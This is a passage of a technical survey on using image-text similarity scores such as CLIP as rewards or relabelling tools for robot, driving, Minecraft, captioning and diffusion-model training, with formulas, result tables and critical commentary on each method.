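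The second change helps the agent reach its first success. FuRL trains two SAC agents, one with the combined reward and one with the task reward alone. They alternate within each episode, every 50, 100, 150 or 200 steps, and both learn from a shared replay buffer. If the bonus has led the first agent to the wrong spot, the second agent can move the arm away. The second agent can also explore from positions it might not have reached by itself. This relay stops once the buffer holds 2,500 steps from successful episodes. The final evaluation uses only the agent with the combined reward.

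The main test used ten Meta-World tasks and LIV, the encoder trained on kitchen videos. The policies received the simulator's data on the robot and objects, so images affected only the reward. The table gives success rates in percent over five training runs:

| Task | Task reward only | With LIV bonus | Bonus and relay | FuRL without goal image | FuRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 0 | 0 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
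| Open a door | 50 | 0 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Close a drawer | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Open a drawer | 20 | 0 | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| Push a puck | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 80 |
| Reach a position | 60 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Close a window | 60 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Open a window | 80 | 40 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Insert a peg | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pick and place | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 37 | 28 | 54 | 70 | 76 |

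The 50% figure for opening a door without a bonus is probably a mistake, because each run counts as either 0% or 100%, and five such runs cannot average 50%. This figure hardly affects the overall average.

The plain LIV bonus reduced the average from 37% to 28%. A plain CLIP bonus made almost no difference, at 38%, while FuRL with CLIP reached 70%. Agents trained on similarity alone never succeeded at any of the ten tasks, with or without goal-baseline regularization.

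The relay and the alignment layers contributed about equally, adding 26 and 22 points. They also depend on each other, because most of the alignment training requires a successful episode. Without the relay, FuRL failed completely at pressing the button and opening the door. Fu and colleagues did not test a relay between two plain agents, so some of the relay's benefit may come from having a second agent to explore. A version of FuRL without the pretrained embeddings did worse than the full method but still better than the task reward alone, so pretraining accounts for only part of the gain.

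Agents learned faster with the prompt "Grab the white handle and open the green drawer" than with "Open a drawer", and they usually did badly when the prompt was just "None".

When the goal position changed between episodes, FuRL's lead shrank. FuRL averaged 64.6% success, compared with 57.4% for the relay without alignment and 49.8% for the task reward alone. Its success at pushing the puck fell from 80% to 6%. The agent had learned to push the puck without gripping it, which is unreliable over longer distances, and the arm sometimes hid the puck or the goal from the camera. Fu and colleagues also kept using the same goal image even though the goal had moved.

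### Reward-Zero and the first frame

FuRL adds similarity to a sparse reward. In Reward-Zero, published in March 2026, Zhang and colleagues add it to a hand-written dense reward. They score each frame with the formula

Φ = 0.7 · cos(image, goal text) − 0.3 · cos(image, first image)

The second term penalises frames that still look like the start of the episode. It can easily dominate the first term, because two images of the same scene have a much higher cosine similarity than an image and a sentence. Suppose the first frame has a similarity of 0.25 with the goal text. Its similarity with itself is 1, so Φ = 0.175 − 0.3 = −0.125. If the arm then swings across the view without making progress on the task, the similarity with the first frame might fall to 0.90, which raises Φ to −0.095. The similarity with the goal text would have to rise from 0.25 to 0.293, a large change for CLIP, to raise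 Φ by the same amount.

This also affects the earlier test of whether the score rises from each frame of a successful episode to the next. Zhang and colleagues chose the formula because CLIP narrowly beat captioning on that test, getting 13 of 18 transitions right against 12. Six of the 18 transitions start from the first frame, where the penalty is at its maximum and any visible change raises the score. The same advantage applies to a second test, in which CLIP correctly scored the last frame above the first in all six episodes. The benchmark contains no failed attempts, so it cannot show whether the formula distinguishes progress from other movement.

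CLIP has a much clearer advantage in speed, taking 5 milliseconds per frame against 2 seconds. Even so, the training experiments call Reward-Zero only once every 25 steps by default.

For training, Zhang and colleagues add a completion bonus:

R = base reward + β · σ(10(Φ − 0.7)) · (1 + increase in Φ)

The base reward is either Φ or its change since the last step, σ is the logistic function, and the increase counts as zero if Φ has fallen. The bonus is not potential-based and can change which policy is best, because an agent that stays in a high-scoring state collects it again at every step. The threshold of 0.7 is puzzling because, with CLIP cosines of around 0.3, Φ can hardly exceed 0.2 and the logistic term stays below 0.01. Yet changing β affected the results, so the experiments presumably used a different threshold or rescaled the scores. A threshold of 0.7 makes more sense for comparing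 a caption with the goal text, since two sentences can score much higher. The paper gives the default β as 0.5 in one place and 0.1 in another.

The published learning curves are for a four-legged robot that has to walk to a target. Over two million steps, PPO with Reward-Zero had a higher success rate and smoother training than PPO with the hand-written reward alone. The paper doesn't give the number of training runs, so the difference could be partly due to chance. The experiment is also weak evidence about sparse rewards, because both agents received a dense reward for walking to the target.

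### Similarity as a guide to exploration

An agent cannot loiter for a bonus that no longer exists. In LAMP, Adeniji and colleagues use similarity only during pretraining and then remove it. The reward during pretraining is

0.9 × novelty + 0.1 × similarity

The novelty score comes from Plan2Explore, a method that trains several networks to predict what will happen next and rewards the agent for reaching states where their predictions disagree. The similarity score comes from R3M, the video-trained model described earlier.

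Each pretraining episode has a different instruction, such as picking up a mug, and often new objects and textures. The policy receives the instruction as input, so it learns many behaviours. Training then continues with an instruction that roughly fits the real task and a hand-written dense reward.

Adeniji and colleagues tested LAMP on simulated robot-arm tasks, with three training runs each. Agents pretrained with LAMP consistently learned faster than agents without pretraining, and they matched or beat agents pretrained on novelty alone. On a cup-lifting task, pretraining with CLIP scores also worked reasonably well. Errors in the similarity score matter less during pretraining, since the policy only has to learn movements that will be useful later.

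Another experiment on the cup task replaced the instructions with snippets of Shakespeare. Without the novelty score, this made little difference, so having many different rewards may have mattered more than what the sentences meant. With the novelty score, the relevant instructions worked much better than the Shakespeare. Adeniji and colleagues suggest that a relevant instruction directs the search for novelty towards useful objects.

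Tam and colleagues (2022) used pretrained embeddings to measure novelty. Such a bonus compares the current frame's embedding with those of earlier frames and rewards the agent if it is far from all of them. If novelty were measured in pixels, a flickering light or a slight turn of the camera could make a familiar room seem new. CLIP's embeddings should change less in these cases than when a new kind of object comes into view. Unlike a similarity reward, this bonus needs no task prompt, and it shrinks as a place becomes familiar, so staying there stops earning reward. But it gives the agent no reason to prefer the drawer in the task over any other unfamiliar object.

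### Describing good and bad driving

"Drive safely" is a poor task prompt, because safe driving can look like almost anything. *LORD* (2024) describes what to avoid instead. Its reward is

1 − cos(image, undesired description)

where the undesired description is about a collision. *LORD* reports that this worked better than describing the desired outcome. The weakness is that a parked car on an empty street looks nothing like a collision, so an agent can collect a high reward without driving anywhere.

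Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024), in *VLM-RL*, found exactly this when they tested LORD's reward in CARLA, a realistic driving simulator. The car averaged 0.17 km/h and completed none of the test routes. Their own method contrasts two descriptions:

C = ½ cos(image, "the road is clear with no car accidents") − ½ cos(image, "two cars have collided with each other on the road")

The program converts C to a number between 0 and 1, with −0.03 or less becoming 0 and 0 or more becoming 1. It then multiplies this number by the maximum speed to get a target speed. The similarity part of the reward is

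(1 − |speed − target speed| / maximum speed) × lane position × heading × stability

The last three factors come from the car's sensors and also lie between 0 and 1. If C is −0.03 or less, the target speed is zero and the car earns most by stopping. If C is −0.015, the target is half the maximum speed. If C is 0 or more, the target is the maximum speed and a parked car earns nothing. Because the factors multiply, the car cannot make up for drifting out of its lane by driving at the right speed. The total reward is a sparse task reward plus ρ times this product.

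Huang and colleagues trained the agents in one town with 20 other cars, then tested them on ten routes. The table compares their method with two versions of LORD, a hand-written reward from ChatScene, and Revolve, whose reward function a language model wrote with the help of human feedback. The results are averages over three training runs:

| Reward | Success rate | Speed at impact (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
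| LORD | 0% | 0.02 |
| LORD with a speed reward | 67% | 2.80 |
| ChatScene (SAC) | 73% | 1.18 |
| Revolve | 83% | 1.53 |
| VLM-RL, desired description only | 75% | 1.47 |
| VLM-RL, undesired description only | 77% | 0.94 |
| VLM-RL, both descriptions | 93% | 0.02 |

LORD's jump from 0% to 67% shows how much a speed reward matters. Using both descriptions instead of one added 16 to 18 points to VLM-RL's success rate. Neither comparison measures CLIP's overall contribution. That would require testing a version with the same sensor factors and a fixed target speed.

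The paper's summary reports a 10.5% lower collision rate and 104.6% more completed routes than the best earlier methods. Both figures come from training, and each is a comparison with a different method. The paper's method collided in 68% of episodes, compared with 76% for Revolve, and completed 4.4 routes per episode, compared with 2.15 for LORD with a speed reward.

The sensor factors also cover events that the descriptions leave out. When a car drove off the road, its similarity to both descriptions fell, so C barely changed. A hand-written penalty for leaving the lane handles this case easily. But an engineer again has to write part of the reward, which similarity rewards were supposed to make unnecessary.

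### Adding pedestrians and a model that describes risks

*DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) adds a second score for dangers that a fixed sentence about colliding cars doesn't mention, such as a child stepping off the pavement. An object detector checks the front camera image for pedestrians, cyclists, motorcycles and animals. If it finds any, the text-generating model Qwen3-VL describes the risk in several recent frames, for example "a pedestrian is crossing the road ahead". CLIP then compares the camera image with this description and with the sentence about a clear road. The method adds the result to C, so a recognised danger lowers the target speed. The models only compute rewards during training, and the finished driving policy runs without them.

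The new tests were harder, with 20 pedestrians, 20 motorcycles and 20 bicycles in addition to 20 cars. The researchers retrained all the methods in this traffic. The table gives averages over three training runs:

| Reward | Success rate | Share of route completed | Collisions per episode | Speed at impact (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LORD | 0% | 3% | 0.07 | 1.5 |
| ChatScene (PPO) | 40% | 44% | 0.60 | 6.1 |
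| Revolve | 40% | 40% | 0.60 | 10.3 |
| VLM-RL | 40% | 51% | 0.10 | 10.1 |
| DriveVLM-RL | 57% | 57% | 0.20 | 1.8 |

DriveVLM-RL succeeded more often than VLM-RL even though it had twice as many collisions. An episode can also fail because the car gets stuck or strays more than three metres from the centre of its lane. About 50% of VLM-RL's episodes failed in these ways, compared with 23% of DriveVLM-RL's. The new score therefore seems to have helped the car complete routes more than it helped it avoid collisions.

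The lower speed at impact is the main safety benefit, but the figure is uncertain. Its standard deviation is 3.0 km/h, which would result if one training run averaged about 5 km/h and the other two almost zero. During training, DriveVLM-RL had a collision in 19% of episodes, compared with 41% for VLM-RL, but it had slightly more collisions per kilometre (1.61 against 1.50).

In another experiment, the researchers removed the penalty for hitting pedestrians, cyclists and motorcycles, and let the episode continue after a collision, to test whether the descriptions alone could teach the car to avoid them. DriveVLM-RL hit an average of 476 over the whole of training, compared with 608 for VLM-RL and 556 for ChatScene. At the end of training, it still hit at least one in 27% of episodes, compared with 34% for VLM-RL and 33% for ChatScene. The descriptions reduced these collisions somewhat, but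 not enough to replace the penalty.

Without the sensor factors, DriveVLM-RL's success rate fell to 40%. It had only 0.10 collisions per episode, but its average speed at impact rose from 1.8 to 9.5 km/h. The researchers note that an agent can earn this reward by staying nearly still, though this car averaged 14.0 km/h, almost as fast as the full version. When Qwen3-VL described every frame instead of only those with a detected hazard, success fell to 30%. The researchers suggest that the model described nonexistent risks on empty roads and that the extra processing delayed the rewards. Each variant's results come from a single training run.

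The methods rarely succeeded in new towns with this traffic. Averaged over four new towns, the success rate was 6% for DriveVLM-RL, 7% for VLM-RL and 14% for ChatScene. DriveVLM-RL again had the lowest average speed at impact, 4.9 km/h compared with about 11 km/h for the other two. In the earlier tests with only cars, VLM-RL had succeeded 70% to 100% of the time in the same four towns, so those results depended heavily on the simpler traffic.

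## Relabelling past behaviour with matching text

Most of the methods so far use an image-text encoder to score an agent's progress on a given instruction. The encoder can also find an instruction that fits what the agent has already done. Suppose someone tells a robot to "put the apple in the bowl", and it puts an orange there. The attempt failed, but it is a good example of "put the orange in the bowl". Hindsight relabelling stores the attempt with the second instruction so that the agent can learn from it.

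The idea comes from reinforcement learning with sparse rewards. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hockey shot that misses the net on the right. The shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so the player can still learn something about aiming from it. The paper's simplest test uses a row of n bits. The agent flips one bit per step and receives −1 for every step until the row matches a target pattern. Forty bits have about a trillion possible patterns, so random flipping almost never finds the target. DQN alone solved the task only up to 13 bits. It solved the task with up to 50 bits when the program also stored a copy of each episode with the goal replaced by the pattern the agent had reached.

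Relabelling requires a rule that takes a state and returns a goal which that state fulfils. For bit patterns the rule is trivial, because the state is the goal. Sentences are harder, partly because several can fit the same state. *Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents* (2023), which uses a text-generating model to write the new label, gives the examples "Lift a banana" and "Lift something yellow". A contrastive encoder cannot write a label, but it can pick the best match from a list of sentences. Alternatively, its embedding of what happened can serve as the goal.

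### From an attempt to a training record

Take the robot with the orange and a list of four candidate sentences. The encoder embeds the recording and each sentence, and a softmax with a temperature of 0.01 turns the cosine similarities into probabilities. The program accepts every sentence with a probability of at least 0.2. The similarities are invented:

| Candidate sentence | Cosine similarity | Probability | Accepted |
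|---|---|---|---|
| "put the orange in the bowl" | 0.31 | 70.5% | Yes |
| "pick up the orange" | 0.30 | 25.9% | Yes |
| "put the apple in the bowl" (the original instruction) | 0.28 | 3.5% | No |
| "open the drawer" | 0.22 | under 0.1% | No |

The program now stores two training records with the same camera images and arm movements, one with the instruction "put the orange in the bowl" and the other with "pick up the orange". An imitation learner trains the policy to make those movements when given those images and either instruction. A reinforcement learner would also store a reward of 1 with each new instruction, and could keep the original instruction with a reward of 0.

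A threshold on the probability can reject a true sentence or accept a false one. If the list also contained "place the orange into the bowl", with a similarity of 0.31, the probability of "pick up the orange" would fall to 15% and the program would reject it, although it is true. And if none of the sentences fits, the closest one can still get a high probability. Similarities of 0.22, 0.18, 0.17 and 0.17 give the first sentence a probability of 97%. Requiring a minimum raw similarity would catch this second error.

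### More descriptions for the same demonstrations

*Robotic Skill Acquisition via Instruction Augmentation with Vision-Language Models* (Xiao, Chan and colleagues, 2022) introduces DIAL, which applies this approach to 80,000 recordings of people steering a robot by remote control in an office kitchen. The operators had followed 551 standard commands, such as "pick water bottle", and had discarded their failed attempts. DIAL therefore adds details that the commands left out, such as which side of the table a can was on, rather than making failed attempts usable.

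People first wrote two descriptions each for 2,800 of the recordings, in their own words, and Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on these 5,600 pairs. CLIP's image encoder embedded the first and last frames of each recording, and a small network merged the two embeddings into one. The fine-tuned model then compared all the recordings with 18,719 candidate sentences, about half from people and half from the language model GPT-3. Labels from CLIP without fine-tuning were much less accurate, as were labels from a model that started from random weights.

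The policy learns purely by imitation and never receives a similarity score. Xiao and colleagues tested it on a real robot with 60 instructions that did not appear in the training data. Policies trained with different selection rules gave these results:

| Selection rule | New labels | Accurate labels | Success on new instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No relabelling | 0 | – | 42.5% |
| Best match | 80,000 | 68.0% | 50.0% |
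| Three best matches | 240,000 | 65.3% | 48.8% |
| Ten best matches | 800,000 | 57.0% | 35.0% |
| Probability of at least 0.1 | 128,422 | 61.9% | 40.0% |
| Probability of at least 0.2 | 38,516 | 68.8% | 60.0% |
| Probability of at least 0.3 | 17,013 | 76.0% | 56.3% |

The best rule raised success by 17.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 33 points from 80 trials per policy. Relabelling therefore probably helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. This rule left more than half of the recordings without a new label, and nearly a third of the labels it accepted were wrong. The two rules with the least accurate labels did slightly worse than no relabelling, though those differences could be due to chance.

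Using the encoder to match instructions to the recording seems to be essential. When Xiao and colleagues varied the instructions without using the images, by swapping in synonyms, having GPT-3 propose alternatives or adding noise to the embeddings, success fell to between 27.5% and 33.8%. DIAL's clearest gain was on instructions about position, such as picking the can on the left, where success rose from 46% to 68%. Because DIAL gives CLIP only the first and last frames, it cannot label how the robot carried out a movement.

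### Learning from the robot's own mistakes

*Policy Adaptation from Foundation Model Feedback* (Ge, Macaluso and colleagues, 2022) relabels a policy's attempts to match what it did. The policy first learns some tasks from demonstrations. It then receives random instructions in a new setting and often gets them wrong. In one case, a robot told to "put the flower in the orange bowl" put a star in a yellow bowl. Given images from before and after the attempt, a fine-tuned CLIP model retrieved the instruction "put the star in the yellow bowl". In the tabletop tests, the method keeps a relabelled attempt only if its raw similarity score exceeds a fixed minimum. The policy then trains on the relabelled attempts, again by imitation.

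In one test, the robot had to put objects of different shapes into bowls of different colours, after training on the shapes and the bowls only in separate tasks. Relabelling raised the success rate from 33.8% to 51.0%. On a real robot using a policy trained in simulation, the average success rate across five settings rose from 36% to 86%, with 50 instructions per setting.

Accurate labels are not always enough for a policy to learn long tasks. In a simulated room that the policy had not seen before, CLIP retrieved the right instruction for 99.3% of the demonstrations, but relabelling raised the policy's success rate on chains of five instructions only from 4% to 11%. Relabelling changes only the text paired with a movement, so it can't add movements that the robot never makes.

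### The future as a goal

The second approach does not use a list of sentences. In *STEVE-1*, Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023) trained a Minecraft agent whose goals are embeddings from MineCLIP, the video-text encoder described earlier. They started from VPT, the model that imitates human players, and fine-tuned it on 54 million frames of play, most of it by hired players and the rest by versions of VPT.

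The program picks a random moment between 15 and 200 steps ahead in a recording and embeds the 16 frames that end there. This embedding is the goal for every step up to that moment, and then the program picks another moment. If a player walks to a tree and breaks a log at step 120, the steps on the way may all have the embedding of a log breaking as their goal. The policy learns to predict the player's next action from the goal and the frames so far, so it learns that walking to the tree leads to a broken log. This is also imitation, and nobody has to label the recordings.

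A user can give the agent a short video of the goal, but a sentence must first be converted into a video embedding because of the modality gap. Lifshitz and colleagues trained a small network to produce a plausible video embedding from a text embedding, using 2,000 clips labelled by hand and 50,000 that MineCLIP matched to sentences automatically. Agents that used text embeddings directly did worse, even when they had been trained with such embeddings as goals. The network also worked for words missing from its training data. After Lifshitz and colleagues removed every sentence containing "dirt" or "dig" from that data, the agent could still dig holes and collect dirt on request.

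The policy tended to ignore its goal and play as VPT would. To counter this, Lifshitz and colleagues hid the goal in 10% of the training examples, so the same network could also predict actions without one. When the agent plays, the program computes both predictions and exaggerates the difference:

score of an action = (1 + λ) × score with the goal − λ × score without it

If an action scores 2.0 with the goal and 1.5 without it, λ = 6 raises its score to 5.0. An action that scores 2.0 either way stays at 2.0. Values of λ between 5 and 7 worked best, and with them the agent collected 15 times as much wood as with λ = 0.

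With suitable instructions, STEVE-1 collected 75 times as much dirt and 4.9 times as much wood as VPT without instructions. In a fairer comparison, against a version of VPT trained to follow text, it collected 3.3 times as much dirt and 4.4 times as much wood in half the playing time, though with only ten episodes per instruction. The amount of dirt also depended on the wording, averaging 9.2 blocks with "get dirt" and 26.7 with a longer prompt that repeated the request in several ways. The comparison with text-trained VPT probably used the longer prompt, in which case most of STEVE-1's lead in dirt came from the wording.

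Lifshitz and colleagues report that STEVE-1 reliably completed 12 of 13 short tasks. They measured performance on some of these tasks by the distance between MineCLIP's embeddings of the goal and the agent's play. Using MineCLIP to evaluate STEVE-1 is less of a concern than using it to evaluate the *MineDojo* agents, since STEVE-1 was not trained to raise the MineCLIP score.

Longer tasks were much harder, since no training goal was more than 200 steps (10 seconds) away. The agent almost always failed when told directly to build a tower or make wooden planks. When it was given a goal for gathering the material and then one for using it, it succeeded 50% of the time on the tower and 70% on the planks. *Optimus-2* (2025) notes that conditioning an imitation policy on a goal has since become common in Minecraft research.

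### Reinforcement learning with text goals

An embedding can also serve as the goal in reinforcement learning. In *ZSON*, Majumdar, Aggarwal and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to find where in a simulated house a photo was taken. The agent receives the photo only as a CLIP embedding. After training, the program replaces this with the embedding of a word such as "sofa", and the agent looks for a sofa. *ZSON* doesn't use relabelling, because the program chooses the photo before the episode begins. The program computes the reward without CLIP, using the agent's exact distance to the target and the direction it faces.

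In one set of houses, the agent found named objects 31.3% of the time, compared with 11.3% for an earlier method that also trained only on photos. Text embeddings worked here without a translation network. Training in 800 houses instead of 72 raised success with object names from 24.7% to 31.3%, although success with photos fell by about one percentage point. The wider variety of goal images apparently made the policy less dependent on details that words don't convey.

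Relabelling with text in reinforcement learning goes back at least to *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), where a language supervisor supplies the sentences that are true of a state. *Grounding Hindsight Instructions in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2022) combines relabelling with SAC and considers only states where the robot has interacted with an object. Both use off-policy algorithms, which can learn from actions chosen for a different goal.

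Newer work relabels behaviour with text-generating models. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) builds on GRPO, an algorithm that runs a group of attempts at one instruction and reinforces those that beat the group's average. If all the attempts fail, there is nothing to reinforce. In that case, the program picks one failed attempt, has a model describe what the robot did, and uses the description as a new instruction. The model then scores every attempt in the group against the new instruction as 0, 0.5 (unclear) or 1. It can also indicate that the robot did nothing meaningful, whereas a program that always takes the best match from a list has to choose a description.

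GRPO normally learns from actions that the policy chose under the instruction it is training on. In a relabelled attempt, the policy chose its actions under the old instruction, so the update includes a correction ratio, the action's probability under the new instruction divided by its probability under the old one. An exact correction would multiply these ratios over all the steps so far. The median ratio for a single step was 0.94, but the median product was about 2 × 10⁻¹², which would reduce the update to almost zero. Xu and colleagues use only the current step's ratio and accept a small bias.

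On simulated robot tasks with altered instructions, the relabelling method took 6 training steps to match what GRPO reached after about 30. On a real robot, success rose from 0% to 56% within 160 attempts, compared with 22% for GRPO. In a separate simulated test, the policy could not close a microwave at first, but some of its attempts matched the instruction "Pull the microwave door open". After training on attempts relabelled this way, it closed the microwave 60% of the time, while plain GRPO stayed at 0%.

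Two other works relabel longer stretches of behaviour. *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation* (2026) has a model write instructions for the whole path that an agent took and then checks that the instructions match the path. In *CoachSI* (2026), a coach guides a robot through a task with short instructions. The program keeps the successful runs and replaces the coaching with the original task instruction, so it doesn't need a model to find the label. The robot's policy then trains on these runs by learning to predict the video, without reinforcement learning.

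### Wrong labels and wrong rewards

An encoder's mistakes do a different kind of harm when it labels behaviour than when it provides the reward. Suppose 100 records are labelled "pick up the orange", but 10 of them show the robot picking up an apple. A policy that imitates these records perfectly will pick up an apple about 10% of the time when given that instruction. If the same encoder provided the reward, a rare error could do much more damage, because the agent would seek out whatever scored highest. A likely example is the agents in Jiang and colleagues' work that looked at the sky while hunting chickens.

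Imitation involves no such search, because the recordings already exist when the encoder labels them. The policy can still learn the wrong meaning for a phrase. Correct labels partly offset random errors, which may be why DIAL worked with nearly a third of its labels wrong. Systematic errors are worse because more data will not correct them. If the encoder always confuses left and right, the policy will reliably pick up the wrong can.

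Lifshitz and colleagues found a systematic error of this kind. Many of the clips that MineCLIP had matched to sentences showed a player hitting a block without breaking it. Given such a clip as its goal, STEVE-1 avoided breaking blocks. Lifshitz and colleagues fixed this by taking each clip from eight steps later, when the block was more likely to break. STEVE-1 also tended to interpret goals too broadly. Given a video of someone punching a cow, it might run to the nearest animal and punch that instead.

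Relabelling within reinforcement learning is an intermediate case. In Xu and colleagues' method, the model's scores determine which actions the policy reinforces, so a consistent mistake could encourage the wrong behaviour. The risk is probably smaller than with a direct similarity reward, because the robot collects its attempts under the original instruction, whose reward comes from actual success. Xu and colleagues also limit how much the relabelled attempts can affect each update.

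## Image-text similarity as a reward for captions and generated images

A similarity score can also serve as the reward for training a model that writes captions or generates images. The model is the policy. For a captioning model, an episode is one caption, and each action adds a word. For an image generator, an episode is one image, and each action removes some noise. The reward usually comes once, at the end of the episode.

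Captioning and image generation avoid some of the problems that arise with robots. The reward comes only at the end, so the model gains nothing by loitering, and there is no simulator to make images look unlike photographs. Captioning is also closer to one half of CLIP's training, since both compare many sentences with one image. But a text or image generator has much more freedom than a robot, because it can produce any string of words or arrangement of pixels, including some that score well and make no sense.

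### More detail, less grammar

Captioning models usually start by imitating captions written by people. Many then go through reinforcement learning with a reward such as CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption's wording matches several human reference captions. The references tend to mention only the most prominent objects, so the models learn to leave out details. Cho, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*, replaced CIDEr with the CLIP score:

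CLIP score = 2.5 × max(cos(image, caption), 0)

Their algorithm, self-critical training, writes two captions for each image. Greedy decoding produces the first by always taking the most likely next word. Beam search produces the second by keeping several promising partial captions and choosing the best at the end. The update to the model is

(score of beam caption − score of greedy caption) × ∇ log P(beam caption)

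If the cosines are 0.32 and 0.30, the scores are 0.80 and 0.75, and the model becomes slightly more likely to write the beam caption. Subtracting one score from the other removes everything that depends only on the image, including the constant offset, but not the effect of wording that raises the similarity with almost any photograph.

Cho and colleagues trained on COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, for 15 passes with imitation and then 25 passes with each reward. In the table, "right image" is how often a CLIP model ranked the original photograph first when given the caption. The last two columns give the percentage of words in people's notes that also appeared in the captions, first for notes on the background and then for notes on relations between objects.

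| Reward | CIDEr | Right image | Background | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 110.3 | 21.8% | 11.6 | 19.8 |
| CIDEr | 124.9 | 20.9% | 13.1 | 22.4 |
| CLIP score | 11.2 | 42.5% | 20.8 | 24.9 |
| CIDEr and CLIP score | 124.6 | 24.4% | 13.0 | 21.7 |
| CLIP score and grammar | 71.0 | 35.8% | 21.8 | 27.5 |

The CLIP reward produced more distinctive captions. They identified the right image more often than the human references did (29.5%), but the test favours them because it also uses CLIP. The notes on background and relations are better evidence because people wrote them.

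The captions also became ungrammatical. One, for a picture of cyclists, ended with "red brick building motion stance p", and another, for an airport, ended with "motion position area motionn". CLIP was trained to match captions with images, not to check grammar, so stray words barely lower the score and may even raise it. The average cosine similarity rose only from about 0.30 to 0.34, while CIDEr fell from 110 to 11. Part of that fall is harmless, because CIDEr also penalises correct details that the references leave out, but the stray words are errors.

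To repair the grammar, Cho and colleagues made bad captions by repeating, removing, inserting, swapping or shuffling words in the references. They then trained a small network on CLIP's text embedding to estimate the probability g that a caption is grammatical. CLIP's text encoder trained along with it, while the image encoder stayed fixed. The new reward was

2 × CLIP score + g

The full gain from the plain CLIP reward, about 0.10 in CLIP score, adds only 0.20 to the reward here, so a model that lowers g by more than 0.20 to get that gain loses reward overall. The repeated words largely disappeared, and most of the added detail remained. The reward needs no reference captions, but the method still uses them for the initial imitation and for training the grammar network.

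Ten annotators compared captions for 50 images. They preferred the repaired model to the CIDEr model by 51% to 31%, with the rest ties. They preferred it to the model trained by imitation alone by 49% to 42%, a gap that could be due to chance even if all 500 judgments were independent. Those two models were about even on relations between objects, at 44.6% and 44.2%. The paper's claim that people strongly preferred the CLIP-trained captions on every criterion is therefore overstated.

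### Learning to caption without paired data

Yu, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *Multimodal Knowledge Alignment with Reinforcement Learning*, went further and taught a language model to describe images without any image-caption pairs of their own. Their method, ESPER, keeps both CLIP and the language model GPT-2 frozen. A small network turns CLIP's image embedding into ten vectors, which GPT-2 processes as if they were the first words of a text. GPT-2 continues the text, CLIP scores the result, and PPO updates only the small network. The main reward is

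50 × cos(image, text) − 10

The reward multiplies the cosine by 50, which widens CLIP's narrow range, and subtracts 10, which removes most of the offset. A cosine of 0.20 therefore gives a reward of 0, and a cosine of 0.22 gives a reward of 1.

Even with GPT-2 frozen, the ten vectors could steer it into nonsense that scores well. Yu and colleagues therefore added three penalties:

- The first is for drifting from the original GPT-2. For each word, it compares the log-probability with the image vectors to the log-probability without them. This is an estimate of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.
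- The second is for words that a text-only model finds very unlikely. The limit depends on length. In a text of ten tokens it applies to tokens with a probability below about 0.1%, and in a text of twenty to those below about 3%.
- The third is for repeated words and phrases of up to three words.

On COCO, ESPER reached a CIDEr score of 29.1 with ordinary GPT-2 and 78.2 when GPT-2 had first been trained on text that included captions, without their images. The best earlier method trained without paired data scored 63.6. CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches reference captions in both style and content, so the gain from caption text is weak evidence of how well the model recognises what is in a picture. A supervised model with the same small network scored 94.4, or 103.1 when it started from ESPER's weights.

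Because GPT-2 itself doesn't change, ESPER can also write in the style of a news report, a blog or a dialogue. Its mistakes show the limits of the reward. Given a photograph of a monk with an umbrella under a clear sky, it wrote about rain in some styles, probably because a caption that mentions rain fits an umbrella well enough to get a good score. It also miscounted people at a table.

### One reward among several

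More recent work uses the CLIP reward to train language models that already accept images or video. In *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to watch a film clip and speak the next line as one of the characters. The model first describes the scene, then reasons about it and answers. CLIP scores only the description, using its highest cosine similarity to frames from the clip.

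Three other rewards cover the format, the similarity of the answer to the real line, and how much the description and reasoning help a frozen model predict that line. These rewards have different scales, so Wang and colleagues combine them with GRPO, the group-based algorithm that also appeared in the work on relabelling. The model produces a group of outputs for the same input, and each reward r becomes an advantage:

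A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four descriptions have cosines of 0.24, 0.25, 0.26 and 0.29. The mean is 0.26 and the standard deviation is about 0.019. Subtracting the mean from each cosine and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. In the total, the CLIP advantage has a weight of 0.8 and the similarity of the answer has a weight of 1.

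Like running normalization, this removes the constant offset and stretches the narrow range, but it does so separately for each input. It can also magnify noise. Cosines of 0.258, 0.259, 0.260 and 0.263 would give the same four advantages, even if the descriptions were equally good.

A language model judge scored the trained model 73.1 out of 100 on average, compared with 69.8 after imitation alone and 73.0 for a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. These results come from a single training run with all four rewards, so they don't isolate CLIP's contribution.

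*GRPO-TTA* (2026) instead uses the CLIP score to adapt an image classifier to new, unlabeled images. It rewards likely class descriptions according to how well they match each image. Average accuracy on ten datasets was 70.5%, compared with 64.6% for CLIP without adaptation.

### Denoising as a series of decisions

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) treats each denoising step of a diffusion model as a decision. In its method, DDPO, the state consists of the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image, and the action is the next, slightly cleaner image. The reward is zero until the last step, when it depends on the final image and the prompt. The 2026 survey *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* still describes the process this way.

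Splitting the process into steps solves a mathematical problem. The probability that a diffusion model will produce a particular picture is too hard to compute exactly. But each step draws the next image from a normal distribution centred on the network's prediction, so its probability has a simple formula. The basic DDPO update is

r(x₀, c) × Σₜ ∇ log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c)

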